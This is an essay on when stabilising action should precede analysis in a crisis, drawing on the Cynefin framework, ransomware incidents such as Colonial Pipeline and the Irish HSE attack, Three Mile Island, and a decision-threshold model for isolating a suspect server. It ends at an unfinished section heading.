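# Acting first in a crisis: when stabilising action should come before analysis, and the risks of letting machines take it

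## What does it mean to act first in a crisis?

To act first in a crisis is to take a step that limits the harm before anyone has worked out its cause. The ordinary advice about decisions is to collect the facts, find the cause and then choose a remedy. One school of crisis management holds that this sequence doesn't work in a small class of emergencies, where the harm grows faster than anyone's understanding of it. In those cases, it advises people to restore some order at once and look for the cause later.

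Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States, acted first on the morning of 7 May 2021. Just before five o'clock, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. Criminals had planted ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The employee told a supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt to all operations. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a committee of Congress that the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it had gone. It feared that the malware had reached, or would reach, the network that runs the pipeline (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*).

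Even with its backups, the company would have needed days to establish the extent of the damage, Blount told lawmakers, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*. Staff scanned the systems for malware, moved some fuel manually, and began returning the whole pipeline to service on the evening of 12 May. Meanwhile the eastern states had fuel shortages and higher prices, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021). Blount maintains that the response stopped the malware from spreading, but he was defending his own company's decision, and nobody can know what would have happened if the pipeline had stayed open. Still, his staff clearly faced a choice between a fifteen-minute shutdown and an inquiry that would take days.

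### The Cynefin framework

A well-known version of the advice to act before analysing appears in the Cynefin framework (pronounced kuh-NEV-in), a tool for working out what kind of decision a situation calls for. Dave Snowden began it at IBM in 1999 as a knowledge management tool that had little to do with emergencies. In his short history, The Cynefin Co's *The evolution of Cynefin over a decade*, he describes the first version as a two-by-two grid crossing expert with non-expert and tacit with explicit knowledge. The name, a Welsh word for habitat or place, came in 2000. By 2002 the framework had five domains and a link to complexity theory, the study of how patterns arise when many parts interact.

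The three-verb formulas that people now quote, such as "act, sense, respond", came out of a meeting at IBM that Snowden remembers as infuriating. He wanted to convince a colleague who thought in linear systems that more than one approach could be valid.

Two publications brought the framework to a wider public. *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) set it out at length in IBM's own journal. *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) rewrote it for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*, and most readers know the domains by the names used in that article.

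The domains differ in how cause relates to effect. In a simple situation ("known" in 2003, "clear" in Snowden's later usage), everyone can see the link, so people sense, categorise and respond. For example, a clerk who receives a loan payment that falls short looks up the terms and applies them. In a complicated situation ("knowable" in 2003), an expert can find the cause, so people sense, analyse and respond. Snowden and Boone's example is a driver who hears the engine knock and takes the car to a mechanic. In a complex situation, people can trace causes only in hindsight, so they should probe, sense and respond, which means running small experiments that can fail safely and building on the ones that work. In a chaotic situation, there is no usable link between cause and effect while it lasts, so people should act, sense and respond. The fifth domain, disorder, is for people who cannot tell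 which of the other four they are in. They should break the situation into parts and assign each part to a domain.

Kurtz and Snowden developed their framework through consultancy and workshops, and they say its value lies more in its effect on the people who use it than in logical argument or empirical verification. Their rule of acting first in chaos did not come from trials in which crews who acted first did better than crews who analysed first.

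### Chaos, and the three steps out of it

Snowden and Boone argue that analysis is useless in chaos because the relations between cause and effect shift constantly, so searching for right answers would be pointless. They class the events of 11 September 2001 as chaotic. Kurtz and Snowden had earlier explained the problem partly in terms of the observer, who perceives no such relations and has no time to investigate. They added that established best practice has probably caused the chaos, and that waiting for a pattern to emerge wastes time.

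The two answers give different results for the Colonial attack, because an attack of this kind is chaotic only in the observer's sense. It had an ordinary cause, and within a month investigators believed they had found part of it: the criminals had come in through an old remote-access profile that nobody was meant to be using. Staff didn't have time to work that out at five in the morning.

Taken literally, the claim about the world would also undercut the advice based on it, because if no action had a predictable effect, nobody would have grounds to prefer one first move to another. The advice makes sense if a few basic causes still have predictable effects in a crisis. A closed valve passes no fuel, and a computer with no network connection cannot infect its neighbours over the network. Someone who acts first relies on effects like these and leaves the subtler ones for later.

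Acting, the first step, means doing something quick and decisive that reduces the turbulence. Snowden and Boone compare it to stanching a wound. They want leaders to give direct orders, since there is no time to ask for input. At Colonial, the first action was the supervisor's stop order.

The next step is sensing, which starts with the effects of the action. Kurtz and Snowden ask for immediate attention to the reaction, and Snowden and Boone ask leaders to find out where stability has returned and where it has not. The first move is therefore partly a way to gather information, or, as Kurtz and Snowden put it, "every intervention is also a diagnostic". Colonial's staff did something close to this when they worked back along the pipeline, collecting readings by hand while they could not see the control network.

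The last step is to respond, though people who pass the rule on sometimes replace "respond" with "analyse". In the original version, analysis belongs only to the complicated domain. Responding in chaos means continuing to work on whatever is still out of order until the situation becomes complex, when there are patterns to explore through safe experiments. A leader who analyses instead, going straight from the first order to an expert inquiry, assumes that the situation has already settled into a form that an expert can analyse, which may not be true.

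Colonial fits this last step rather badly. After the shutdown, its staff brought in a forensic firm and scanned their systems methodically, which is analysis. The 2003 paper allows for this, because Kurtz and Snowden describe two ways out of chaos. Leaders can impose order from above and bring the situation directly into the known or knowable domain. Or they can start several smaller interventions and let new patterns form around them, an approach the paper calls swarming, which leads into the complex domain.

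Kurtz and Snowden give the example of a panicked crowd in a burning theatre. Telling people to "come towards the back of the theatre" helps only those who know where the back is. Telling them that the blinking orange lights are above the exit doors helps people wherever they are standing. Imposed order can be useful, as when a police officer calms a crowd, but Kurtz and Snowden warn that it tends to become rigid until it too breaks down. The 2007 version of the rule included only the move from chaos into complexity.

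### The limits its authors set

Snowden and Boone qualify the rule more than its popularity suggests. They write that chaotic situations are "mercifully rare", and they think it is a mistake that most recipes for leadership come from examples of good crisis management. The danger signs they list for chaos include a command-and-control style that continues longer than needed and a cult of the leader.

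Snowden and Boone use Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York in September 2001, to show both the value and the limits of a top-down style. They credit him with exceptional effectiveness after the attacks, when he issued directives and acted to re-establish order. But people widely criticised him for using the same style in the ordinary work of a mayor, and for suggesting that the city postpone elections so that he could maintain stability. Snowden and Boone argue that some leaders do worse after a crisis because they cannot change their style when the situation changes. Success makes this harder, because admirers surround the leader and cut off accurate information. Snowden and Boone therefore recommend encouraging advisers to challenge the leader's view once the crisis has abated.

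A second case narrows the rule further, because only part of the crisis called for acting first. Walter Gasior was deputy police chief in Palatine, near Chicago, when a gunman killed seven people at a fast-food restaurant there in January 1993, and he handled much of the aftermath. Snowden and Boone class only one part of his job as chaotic, which was getting information out through the media at once to check the first panic. They class running the department's routine work as simple, bringing in experts as complicated, and calming the town over the following weeks as complex. To calm the town, he set up a forum where parents, teachers, students and business owners could share their concerns. Orders from above would have been wrong for that problem, even though it came from the same crime as the first panic.

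Both cases are illustrations chosen after the outcome was known. They show how the rule applies but give little evidence of how often it succeeds, because they include no leader who acted fast and made matters worse to compare with Giuliani and Gasior. Another objection is that people in a crisis may be unable to recognise chaos in time to use the rule.

### Hard constraints, and the power to impose them

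A field guide to crises from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2021), turned the rule into something closer to a procedure. Snowden wrote it during the COVID-19 pandemic with Alessandro Rancati, a member of the Centre's staff. Under the guide, people first ask whether they had thought the event possible or plausible, whether they have contingency plans for it, and whether they are sure they are assessing it correctly. If every answer is yes, the guide advises them to carry out their plan while watching for outlying signs that their first assessment was wrong. It also advises them to mark clearly where the crisis begins and ends.

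Anyone who has to answer no should be careful with planned processes. In either case, the first immediate action is to set what the guide calls draconian constraints, meaning hard limits on what people may do, with no exceptions. These limits are meant to gain time to observe and choose a strategy, and don't have to solve anything themselves. The next priority is to find short-term actions that leave as many options open as possible, because a heavy early commitment is hard to undo if the crisis changes.

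The guide then warns against constraints that are too rigid or last too long, which conflicts slightly with "no exceptions". The two mostly fit together if the strict rules apply only early in the crisis. People will accept an authoritarian step in the first days but become less willing as the crisis goes on, and a rigid constraint holds for a while and then fails catastrophically. During the pandemic, confining people to their homes relieved overloaded health systems, but governments could not enforce it indefinitely without a backlash, and some European states moved to curfews as a more flexible limit. After the opening decisions, the guide recommends that leaders coordinate and leave decisions to people with local knowledge.

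It also warns against trusting plans completely. It cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, a familiar task, and 83 per cent failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Similarly, a plan prepares people to see the crisis they planned for. Colonial's employees had trained for a shutdown, the company's first move, and all had authority to stop work, but according to KTVZ the company had no dedicated plan for ransomware.

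That preparation matters because acting first requires an action that works. Snowden had made this point in The Cynefin Co's blog post *The Chaotic domain* (2013), which combines two questions. The first is whether people entered chaos deliberately, thought it plausible, or were taken by surprise. The second is whether, once there, they can impose constraints easily, cannot impose them at all, or do not know if they can.

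People who can easily impose constraints can manage even an unforeseen collapse. They need a planned response, which Snowden describes as the whole business of contingency planning, and they may be able to use the collapse to innovate. Entering chaos on purpose is sensible only when constraints are this easy to impose. People who foresaw a possible crisis but don't know how to constrain it need prompt, authoritarian crisis management, and Snowden calls their position the last chance saloon. If they can't impose constraints at all, they can only go along with events and hope. When people neither expected the collapse nor can constrain it, it ends, barring great luck, in what he calls "death and rebirth".

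Colonial Pipeline was fortunate that a supervisor could close 5,500 miles of pipe with one order. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what would work for organisations that cannot shut down this way.

### One suspect server

Suppose that at two in the morning a hospital's monitoring software records a file server rewriting thousands of files a minute, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The technician on duty can disconnect the server from the network, or leave it connected and investigate.

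Cutting off the server is a *containment action*, a step that stops harm from spreading without removing its cause. Any ransomware on the server is still there afterwards, and if the attackers came in with a stolen password, that password still works. The hospital might instead let the software cut the connection automatically whenever the rate passes a thousand files a minute, a condition called the *trigger*.

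The *diagnosis* is the belief about what is happening that the action is based on. The technician who pulls the cable believes that the cause is ransomware. When the software acts alone, nobody has to make a diagnosis at the time, but the rule still depends on one, because whoever wrote it supposed that files changing that fast meant an attack. A scheduled job that compresses old scans could change files just as fast. So the trigger can measure the rate of change correctly while the diagnosis is wrong.

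The technician can make two errors. Isolating the server when the cause was the compression job is a *false containment*, an action against something harmless, and the wards lose access to their files for nothing. If the cause was ransomware and the technician waits, that is a *missed containment*, a failure to contain a real threat in time. Waiting is also a choice that can harm someone, which is easy to forget when the alternative is to break something that works.

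The Colonial example also shows that acting first still requires a rough diagnosis. Colonial's staff saw a ransom note on one network and took it to mean that malware might reach another. They did not know the attack's origin, extent or method, and the rule lets people postpone those questions. But people still need some idea of the threat to choose isolation over, say, evacuation. Colonial also shows that the two errors are harder to tell apart in a large system than on one server. The attack was real, so the shutdown as a whole was not false containment, but if the pipeline's control network was clean, that part of the response targeted something harmless.

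Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), missed several chances to contain a ransomware attack in the same month. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, dates the break-in to 18 March 2021, after an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was in monitor mode, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, which draws on the review, and nobody identified an incident. The attacker reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and seven hospitals over the next five days. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE's technology office on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed about unhandled threats on 13 May. The HSE did not open a security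 investigation in response to any of these warnings, and the ransomware ran at 1 a.m. on 14 May.

The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet to contain and assess the attack. This removed the attacker's access, but it also left clinicians without patient records or laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, although the encryption alone would have accounted for some of that. There had been accurate warnings for six weeks, but no diagnosis that anyone would act on. PwC found that one hospital and the Department of Health had prevented an attack on their own networks on 13 May, the day before the HSE's shutdown.

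## How can people tell that action should come before analysis?

People can use the rule for chaos only after they have decided that a situation is chaotic, which is itself a diagnosis. They have to make that diagnosis with little information and no time to collect more. The hospital technician with the suspect server doesn't know whether to pull the cable or call an expert.

Snowden and Boone accept part of this objection. They write that leaders must diagnose which of the first four domains they are in, and that the fifth, disorder, is particularly hard to recognise from the inside. But disorder and chaos call for opposite responses. *Integrating Disaster Response Tools for Clinical Leadership* advises leaders to act immediately in chaos, but in disorder to gather more information until the situation fits a category. *Leading in Uncertainty*, a Canadian government job aid, describes gathering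 information as the only thing a leader in disorder can do. The two states probably feel much the same in the moment. Mistaking disorder for chaos can lead to false containment, and mistaking chaos for disorder can lead to missed containment.

Doctors who like the framework have run into the same difficulty. Kempermann (2017), in *Cynefin as Reference Framework to Facilitate Insight and Decision-Making in Complex Contexts*, says it is crucial to diagnose chaos correctly and distinguish it from complexity. His example of chaos is an acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. He argues that doctors should dissolve the clot as fast as they can and leave all further diagnosis until later. But calling the stroke ischaemic is already a diagnosis. Other strokes come from bleeding, which a clot-dissolving drug makes worse, and the two kinds can look alike at the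 bedside. Hospitals therefore make a very fast first diagnosis by scanning the brain before they give the drug.

In *Diagnostic Reasoning in Internal Medicine. Cynefin Framework Makes Sense of Clinical Complexity*, Corazza and Lenti (2021) give the better example of an unconscious patient with a ruptured spleen and severe blood loss after a car accident. Doctors can start resuscitation without knowing much about the patient's other illnesses. Corazza and Lenti also warn that not noticing one is in the wrong context can have dire consequences, and they say medicine has no universally accepted tool for measuring how complex a case is.

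### What critics and defenders say

Some critics think acting first is wrong even when people recognise chaos correctly. Tom Graves, a consultant, argues in Tetradian's *More on chaos and Cynefin* that rushing to escape from chaos "may well lose us the information that we most need", and that people often do better to stand still. Snowden replied in the comments that Graves was building a different model and should give it a different name, because chaos in Cynefin means randomness.

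Most emergencies, like the Colonial attack, have an ordinary cause that leaves traces, unlike a truly random situation, which would contain no information to lose. A technician who switches off an infected computer erases its working memory, which may contain the attacker's tools. Graves is right to worry about this, but his own suggestions, which draw partly on his work on dowsing, are no better supported by evidence than Snowden's rule. In a 2024 blog post, Snowden conceded that he may have been overconfident in thinking his use of "chaos" was clear, and he set out several meanings of the word.

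Jackson (2021), in *A Critical Systems Thinking overview of the 'GAPPS'*, reviews the European field guide and objects that it ignores conflicts of interest and the exercise of power. This matters for diagnosis because whoever declares an emergency often gains authority from it, as Giuliani would have if New York had postponed its elections. Radej, in *Cynefin hits again*, complains that the guide's approach gives no logical justification for its results, but this social media post is short and mostly assertion.

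Little testing has been done that could settle the dispute. Kempermann searched PubMed, the main database of medical research, in September 2017 and found only ten reports with Cynefin as a keyword. Most concerned public health, and none dealt with decisions in medical emergencies. *Amidst Uncertainty -- or Not?* (2021) used the domains to analyse decisions in software startups, and challenged the common belief that such companies work somewhere between complexity and chaos. The study used the framework empirically but didn't test it. A test would give several crews the same unfolding incident, check whether they put it in the same domain, and compare the results of acting first with those of analysing first.

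Cynefin's defenders mostly make a smaller claim. French (2012), a statistician, values it because it helps people recognise which methods of analysis and modelling suit a given context. A framework can do this without sorting every case correctly, since disagreement about which domain a case belongs to may itself be informative. But this defence works best when people have time to discuss the disagreement.

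In *Creating a healthcare variant CYNEFIN framework to improve leadership and urgent decision-making*, Lane, Clay-Williams and colleagues (2021) suggest that hospital leaders treat an unclear emergency as chaotic by default, make it safe by the least intrusive means available, and then probe for more information. If a hospital learns that a staff member with infectious measles has worked in its emergency department, the leader should first assemble a team, isolate the colleague and start identifying vulnerable patients. These steps do little harm if the risk turns out to be small.

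The default works less well when the effect of even a mild action depends on the cause. Lane and colleagues mention giving intravenous fluid to a patient with a fast pulse and low blood pressure before anyone knows the reason. This helps a patient who is bleeding but can harm one whose heart is failing. The advice therefore reduces the need for diagnosis without removing it, and Lane and colleagues acknowledge that research is still needed to show whether the advice works.

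### Learning by acting

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, gave the best-known theoretical account of why people might have to act before they understand. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), he argues that people in a crisis often learn what they are facing by doing something and watching what happens. Someone who waits for an explanation may never get one, because the facts needed to support it appear only once someone acts.

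The hospital technician can learn this way by pulling the server's network cable. If a program on another computer is rewriting the server's files over the network, the rewriting will stop, but it may continue if the program is running on the server itself. Either result narrows down the cause. Pulling the power lead would also stop the damage, but the technician would learn much less.

Weick also argues that action both reveals a crisis and changes it, so people partly create the situation they are trying to understand. For example, an intruder who sees one server drop off the network may realise that someone has noticed the attack and start encrypting the others. Weick describes the choice as a trade-off between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion". His main case was the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India.

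Weick adds that someone who has acted publicly, by choice and in a way that is hard to reverse needs a reason for the action, and tends to hold on to that reason when new evidence contradicts it. A manager who has closed a factory because of a suspected cyberattack has a motive to keep believing the attack happened. Weick also thinks that people notice more of a problem when they believe they can do something about it, so a crew with several possible actions may see the situation more accurately than one with none.

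This supports acting first only when the action is small enough to learn from safely. Kurtz and Snowden are right that every intervention is also a diagnostic, but an intervention can produce the symptoms that people then diagnose.

### Experts and goalkeepers

Experienced people often seem to know what to do before they can explain why. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience and examined 156 of their decisions. In more than 80 per cent of the decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. They found evidence that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent.

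Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't die down as it should have, and the living room was strangely quiet and too hot for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. When he gave the order, he didn't know what was wrong, only that the fire wasn't behaving like an ordinary kitchen fire, but leaving was safe under almost any explanation.

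This evidence is limited because the commanders described their decisions afterwards, and because the study shows how experts decide more clearly than how often they are right. Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement. The paper concludes that such intuition deserves trust only when the environment has regular patterns and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. House fires meet these conditions fairly well, but a company's first major ransomware attack doesn't, at least for the people who work there. Lane and colleagues warn that in hospitals, too, an expert under time pressure may follow a familiar script that doesn't fit the patient.

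People may also act because doing nothing feels worse. Michael Bar-Eli, Ofer Azar and colleagues (2007) looked for this habit in professional football in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has to choose a direction at about the moment of the kick, before seeing clearly where the ball is going. The researchers collected 286 penalties from top leagues and championships, and judges recorded where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did.

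The kickers sent 32.2 per cent of the balls to the left, 28.7 per cent to the centre and 39.2 per cent to the right. The goalkeepers jumped left or right 93.7 per cent of the time and stayed in the centre only 6.3 per cent of the time. Those who stayed saved a third of the penalties, compared with about one in seven for those who jumped left and one in eight for those who jumped right. Bar-Eli and colleagues argue that goalkeepers jump so often because the norm is to jump, which makes them feel worse about a goal scored while they stand still. A survey of 32 top professional goalkeepers supported the idea that this is the norm.

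The advantage of staying put was probably smaller than those figures suggest. Only 18 goalkeepers stayed in the centre, and ten of them happened to face a ball kicked there. They saved six of those ten shots and none of the other eight. A goalkeeper who stayed in the centre for all 286 kicks and saved central shots at the same rate would save about 17 per cent overall, against roughly 13 per cent for those who jumped. Kickers would also soon start aiming at the corners.

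A penalty also differs from most emergencies because the goalkeeper cannot gain time by waiting. Still, the study shows that trained professionals can prefer a visible action to a better alternative when other people are judging them. *Leading in Uncertainty* similarly warns that people under stress become more likely to fall back on their default preference for action. A crisis manager should therefore not treat a strong urge to act as evidence that the situation is chaotic. The fire lieutenant, by contrast, could at least point to a specific mismatch between the fire he expected and the one in front of him.

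### Protecting functions without naming the accident

The nuclear power industry found a way to rely less on recognition after an accident in which people overruled machines that had acted correctly. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room had gone out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually shut.

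About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, injecting some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. They concluded that the system had too much water, when it was actually losing water through the valve. About two and a half minutes after the injection began, they switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The top of the core later boiled dry, and around half of the core melted.

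A commission appointed by President Carter reported later that year, in *The Need for Change*, that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during its early stages. The automatic system had turned the cooling on in response to low pressure, without identifying the stuck valve. That action was right for almost any leak.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators had procedures written for particular accidents. They had to work out whether they were dealing with, say, a broken pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube before they could open the matching instructions. A crew that misdiagnosed the accident could follow the wrong procedure perfectly and make things worse. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures, and in its 1982 guidelines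 it asked for instructions based on symptoms and safety functions.

In the version for reactors built by Westinghouse, the crew protects six critical safety functions: keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, making sure the heat has somewhere to go, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the cooling system. For each function, a crew member answers a short tree of questions about instrument readings, and the answers lead to a colour. Green means the function is secure, and red means the crew must leave whatever procedure they are using and restore that function at once. The crew works through the trees in order of importance and repeats the checks throughout the emergency.

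Under such procedures, the operators at Three Mile Island would have needed more than a high level in the pressuriser before cutting back the emergency water. They would also have had to check that the pressure was stable or rising, and that the water was safely below its boiling point at that pressure. The pressure was falling, and within minutes the water was close to boiling, so the pumps would have stayed on. Nobody would have needed to find the stuck valve first, because a cracked pipe, a failed seal and a stuck valve all let water escape, and the first remedy for each is to add more.

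This needs less diagnosis because many possible accidents threaten the same few functions, so the operators only have to recognise which function is failing. They can look for the cause while the core stays cool. The Westinghouse procedures also include separate instructions for particular accidents, which the crew can follow once it has identified one.

But engineers have to do much of the diagnosis in advance. They must assume that their list of functions is complete, that the instruments are accurate enough to show which function is failing, and that the crew has working equipment to restore it. They must also know when protecting one function endangers another. For example, cold water cools the core but can crack a hot, pressurised reactor vessel. Operators also can't respond to symptoms that their instruments fail to show. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami knocked out power to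 most of the instruments, and a gauge in reactor 1 later showed water above the fuel when the fuel was already exposed.

Crews still need some understanding of the whole situation. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis observed crews from two plants in 38 simulator runs of deliberately difficult accidents. In several cases, crews coped with something the procedures did not fully cover, because they had formed their own picture of what was happening. The procedures make early action less dependent on a correct diagnosis, but people who stop thinking about the cause lose a backup for when the procedures fall short.

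### Three British cyberattacks

Companies under cyberattack rarely have a list of safety functions like a reactor's, and they often have to choose between leaving their systems running and shutting down much of the business. Three British companies each faced a version of this choice in 2025.

Marks and Spencer (M&S), which sells clothing and food, was the first. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that attackers got in on 17 April by impersonating someone, and that the company discovered them two days later. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that the attackers used ransomware to encrypt the company's servers. M&S took no online orders from 25 April until 10 June. In May, it estimated that the attack would reduce its annual operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. It later received £100 million from insurers.

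The Co-op, a member-owned group best known for its food shops, shut down part of its IT systems at the end of April. People claiming to be the attackers complained to the BBC that the company had disconnected its own network before they could deploy ransomware. The attackers had already copied the personal data of all 6.5 million members, and some shops ran short of food while the ordering systems were down. In its half-year results in September, the Co-op reported £206 million in lost revenue and £80 million in lost profit, and expected the lost profit to reach £120 million over the full year.

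The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also disconnected its systems soon after discovering an attack at the end of August. Its factories stopped and did not begin a phased restart until 8 October. JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter, in addition to lost sales. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades major cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers with no orders to fill. It had earlier estimated the combined cost of the M&S and Co-op attacks at £270 million to £440 million.

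The Co-op disconnected early and suffered less than M&S, which acted later. The early disconnection probably helped, because rebuilding encrypted servers takes much longer than reconnecting clean ones. But timing may not explain the whole difference, since JLR says it also disconnected early, and its case was by far the most expensive of the three.

The comparison has other problems too. The Co-op's attack was much easier to diagnose, because M&S had announced its own eight days earlier and any British retailer with odd activity on its network had reason to suspect the same criminals. The businesses also depend on their computers in different ways. A food shop can keep selling what is on its shelves for a while, but M&S sells a large share of its clothing online, and a modern car factory can't run for long without the systems that order and track parts. The published costs aren't directly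 comparable either, since the figures for M&S and the Co-op are reductions in each company's own profit, while the £1.9 billion for JLR includes losses at other companies. Nobody outside the investigations knows how far each group of attackers had got when the company acted, or what they would have done next.

So we can't tell from the three cases how much damage early disconnection prevents, but they show that the disruption it causes varies enormously. A company can estimate that disruption before an attack, when it has time to find out which parts of the business could keep working without the network.

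### An attack that wasn't one

All three companies were right that someone was attacking them. Cloudflare, however, wrongly suspected an attack on 18 November 2025. Its network carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and shortly before 11:30 am London time many of those sites began to return error messages. Cloudflare's engineers at first thought the cause might be a huge attack in which criminals flood a network with traffic.

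The suspicion was reasonable. The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, and Cloudflare's public status page also failed, although it ran on separate infrastructure. The status page failure turned out to be a coincidence. According to the company's own report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the outage began with a change to database permissions, which made the database put duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size, exceeded a fixed limit, and crashed the software that handles web traffic. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and while the change was still spreading, some files were good and others were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

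For the first hour and a half, the engineers focused on an internal storage service that seemed to be causing the trouble. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but neither fixed it. At 13:05, they moved that service and another onto an older version of the traffic software, and the errors fell. They still hadn't traced the fault to the oversized file, but they had found a component they could bypass. By 14:30, they had stopped the bad files, restored an earlier good one, and got most traffic flowing normally again.

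## When is acting first worth the risk of a false alarm?

A wrong guess about the cause, like the one at Cloudflare, does only as much harm as the action people take because of it. The hospital technician can't rule out either containing a false alarm or failing to contain a real problem, but it is possible to compare the average harm from each error.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the harm done by a false containment, D the harm a real threat does each minute, and T the number of minutes analysis takes. Assume for now that analysis always finds the right answer, and that the act of containing a real attack does the same harm whether it happens early or late.

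If the technician isolates the server at once, the error to worry about is a harmless cause, so the average loss is (1 − p) × C. If the technician analyses first, a harmless cause leads to no loss, but a real attack runs for T minutes, and the average loss is p × D × T. The cost of containing a real attack appears on both sides and cancels out. Isolating first is cheaper when p × D × T is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

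p > C / (C + D × T)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless isolation costs £20,000, ransomware does £5,000 of damage a minute, and analysis takes 30 minutes. Waiting then costs £150,000 if the attack is real, and the threshold is 20,000 / 170,000, or about 0.12, so a one-in-eight chance of an attack is enough to justify pulling the cable. If analysis takes two minutes, waiting costs £10,000 and the threshold rises to 20,000 / 30,000, or about 0.67. With the same one-in-eight chance, the technician should analyse first.

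So faster analysis weakens the case for acting first, and a hospital that buys a better diagnostic tool should become more reluctant to pull cables. Faster attacks strengthen the case. The formula contains only the product of D and T, so if attacks do damage fifteen times as fast and analysis is also fifteen times as fast, the case for acting first is unchanged.

Real threats rarely do harm at a steady rate. The attackers in the Irish health service's network did little visible harm for eight weeks and then encrypted its systems overnight. An hour's delay in responding would probably have made no difference in early April, but just after midnight on 14 May it could have allowed nearly all the harm. In such cases, D × T must represent all the harm expected during the delay, including the chance that the delay runs past a point of no return.

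C also depends on T, because a server isolated by mistake stays offline until somebody clears it. Suppose the £20,000 is made up of £8,000 to disconnect and restart the server and £400 for each of 30 minutes offline. With a two-minute analysis, a needless isolation costs £8,800, and the threshold is about 0.47 instead of 0.67. A quick analysis is still a reason to look first, but a weaker one than in the simple version.

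### Treat, test or wait

In 1975, the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this kind of threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model with four outcomes, since a patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not get the treatment. The threshold equals the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. In the server example, C is the harm and D × T is the benefit.

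The threshold for treatment varies greatly between illnesses. Doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be almost certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. The threshold is also lower for severely ill patients, because withholding treatment does them more harm. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* acknowledges that there is no agreed way to calculate the threshold for a given disease. Security teams are unlikely to find it easier to calculate their own.

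In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the possibility of a test, which turns one threshold into two. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds.

The formula for the server gives the upper threshold, taking into account the harm from delay while staff investigate. If analysis also takes up staff time, a lower threshold applies too. Suppose that investigating an alarm costs £500 and that uncontained ransomware would do £650,000 of damage. A 30-minute investigation limits the damage to £150,000, so it saves £500,000 if the attack is real. It is worth £500 only when the chance of an attack is above 0.001, or one in 1,000. Below that, the hospital should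 ignore the alarm. Between 0.001 and about 0.12, it should investigate with the server still connected, and above 0.12 it should isolate the server first.

Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for tests that make mistakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives the calculation, which includes a test's false positives and false negatives as well as its correct results. Suppose the technician's two-minute check misses 5 per cent of real attacks and wrongly identifies 10 per cent of harmless events as attacks. If the hospital rebuilds every server it isolates, whatever the check shows, isolating first protects the hospital from attacks the check would miss. The threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.30.

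But a hospital would more likely isolate the server, run the same check, and reconnect it if it passes. The hospital would then reconnect the same 5 per cent of infected servers that it would have left connected under the other policy, and the threshold would go back up to about 0.65. Acting first protects against slow analysis, but it protects against bad analysis only if people use the time they gain to analyse the problem better.

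### What an alarm says about the odds

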